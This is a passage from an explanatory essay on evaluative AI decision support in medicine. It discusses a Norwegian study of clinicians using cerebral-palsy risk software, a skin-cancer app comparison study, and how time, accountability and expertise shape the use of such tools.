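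The graph also shows when the predicted risk rose, but not why. The clinicians guessed that the clenched fist caused the rise, but something else in the same few seconds may have caused it. Running the clip again without the hand's movements could have tested this guess. Sporsem and colleagues recognise that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the system and then give its predictions too much weight.

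The software and the clinicians seriously disagreed only about the eighth infant. The software predicted a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a standard assessment of the infant's movements, and the child did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

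That could be an excellent outcome or a false alarm that worried a family for months. Sporsem and colleagues did not measure whether decisions became more accurate. Their evidence, from 73 hours of observation in the clinic, eight interviews with developers and ten team meetings, is about how the clinicians worked and what made them willing to use the software. The eight broad agreements aren't much evidence of accuracy, since nine out of ten infants in the screening programme don't have cerebral palsy. Software that always predicted a low risk would have agreed with the clinicians about as often. Two of the paper's authors were also informants in the study, and the hospital and university may profit if the software reaches the market.

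### Evaluative AI for skin cancer

Skin cancer diagnosis matches Miller's proposal more closely, since he used it for his own prototype. One study compares recommendation-driven and hypothesis-driven support for this task. It uses EvaSkan, the app in which Le and colleagues applied weight of evidence to skin images.

The study's web page, *Domain 2*, describes three stages. Participants first answer questions about their role and their experience with skin cancer and AI. They then diagnose lesions with two versions of the app, one recommendation-driven and one hypothesis-driven. They assign a likelihood to each of seven diagnoses, according to the instructions in *Overview*. They compare the two versions on four scales from −5 to +5 and finally discuss them in an interview.

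This design is well suited to isolating the effect of the format because each person uses both versions of the same app. The likelihoods can show whether diagnoses improve, but the ratings and interviews mainly show what people prefer. The background questions allow for participants with no experience diagnosing skin cancer, so the results for experts and beginners should be read separately.

Experts may be most useful for judging the evidence. The study's descriptions of the app's seven concepts list irregular pigmentation twice and dark irregular pigmentation once, so adding their weights could count much the same observation three times. Another concept is lines caused by hair, which Le and colleagues give as an example of evidence that a doctor should ignore. A dermatologist could spot both problems quickly, whereas a lay participant might just add up the bars. The interviews cover the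 quality of the evidence and anything people noticed in the image on their own, so experts could mention such faults there.

Miller describes a series of design workshops with clinicians in an abstract published by Metro South Health, a public hospital service in Queensland. His team used the results to build two diagnosis tools. The clinicians valued tools that supported thinking together, fitted the way they already made decisions, and helped them understand why the software treated a feature as important. They also worried about people "gaming the system", which might include choosing a hypothesis in order to collect evidence for a decision already made. These findings are opinions about the tools, and Miller says the next step is a larger controlled study with members of the International Dermatology Society.

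### Time, accountability and expertise

Some forms of support take more of a professional's time than others. A critic can comment only when it finds a possible problem, so most of the extra time goes to those cases. A matrix takes the same work on every case, which may be why some analysts skipped steps. The clinicians in Norway spent extra time replaying videos, and Sporsem and colleagues warn that evaluative AI may disappoint people who expect it to raise productivity. A critic would fit into the working day of a loan officer with forty files much more easily than a matrix. When decisions are urgent, even a clear summary of the evidence may not be enough. In the experiment with simulated medical emergencies, experts improved only when they also got a recommendation.

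Hanne told the researchers that she wanted to judge each prediction for herself because she would have to answer for the final decision. People paid a few pounds to estimate house prices don't have this responsibility, which supports Miller's view that studies of them may understate how carefully experts would use the evidence. But accountability can also make a professional more likely to follow the AI. A doctor who overrules a recorded risk of 76% and turns out to be wrong will find that hard to defend, so she may order more tests even when she trusts her own assessment. None of these studies distinguished careful use of a prediction from defensive use.

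Expertise seems to matter most when the evidence needs interpretation. The Norwegian clinicians could dismiss a clenched fist because they knew how often healthy infants clench their fists. That skill is scarce, and in Norway it is mostly found in the largest hospitals, so some families travel long distances for an examination. This scarcity is one of the main reasons for building the software. A local doctor without the specialists' training could replay the same five seconds and notice the same fist, but she would have little basis for deciding whether it mattered. She might need a recommendation more than the specialists do, but would be less able to tell when it was wrong.
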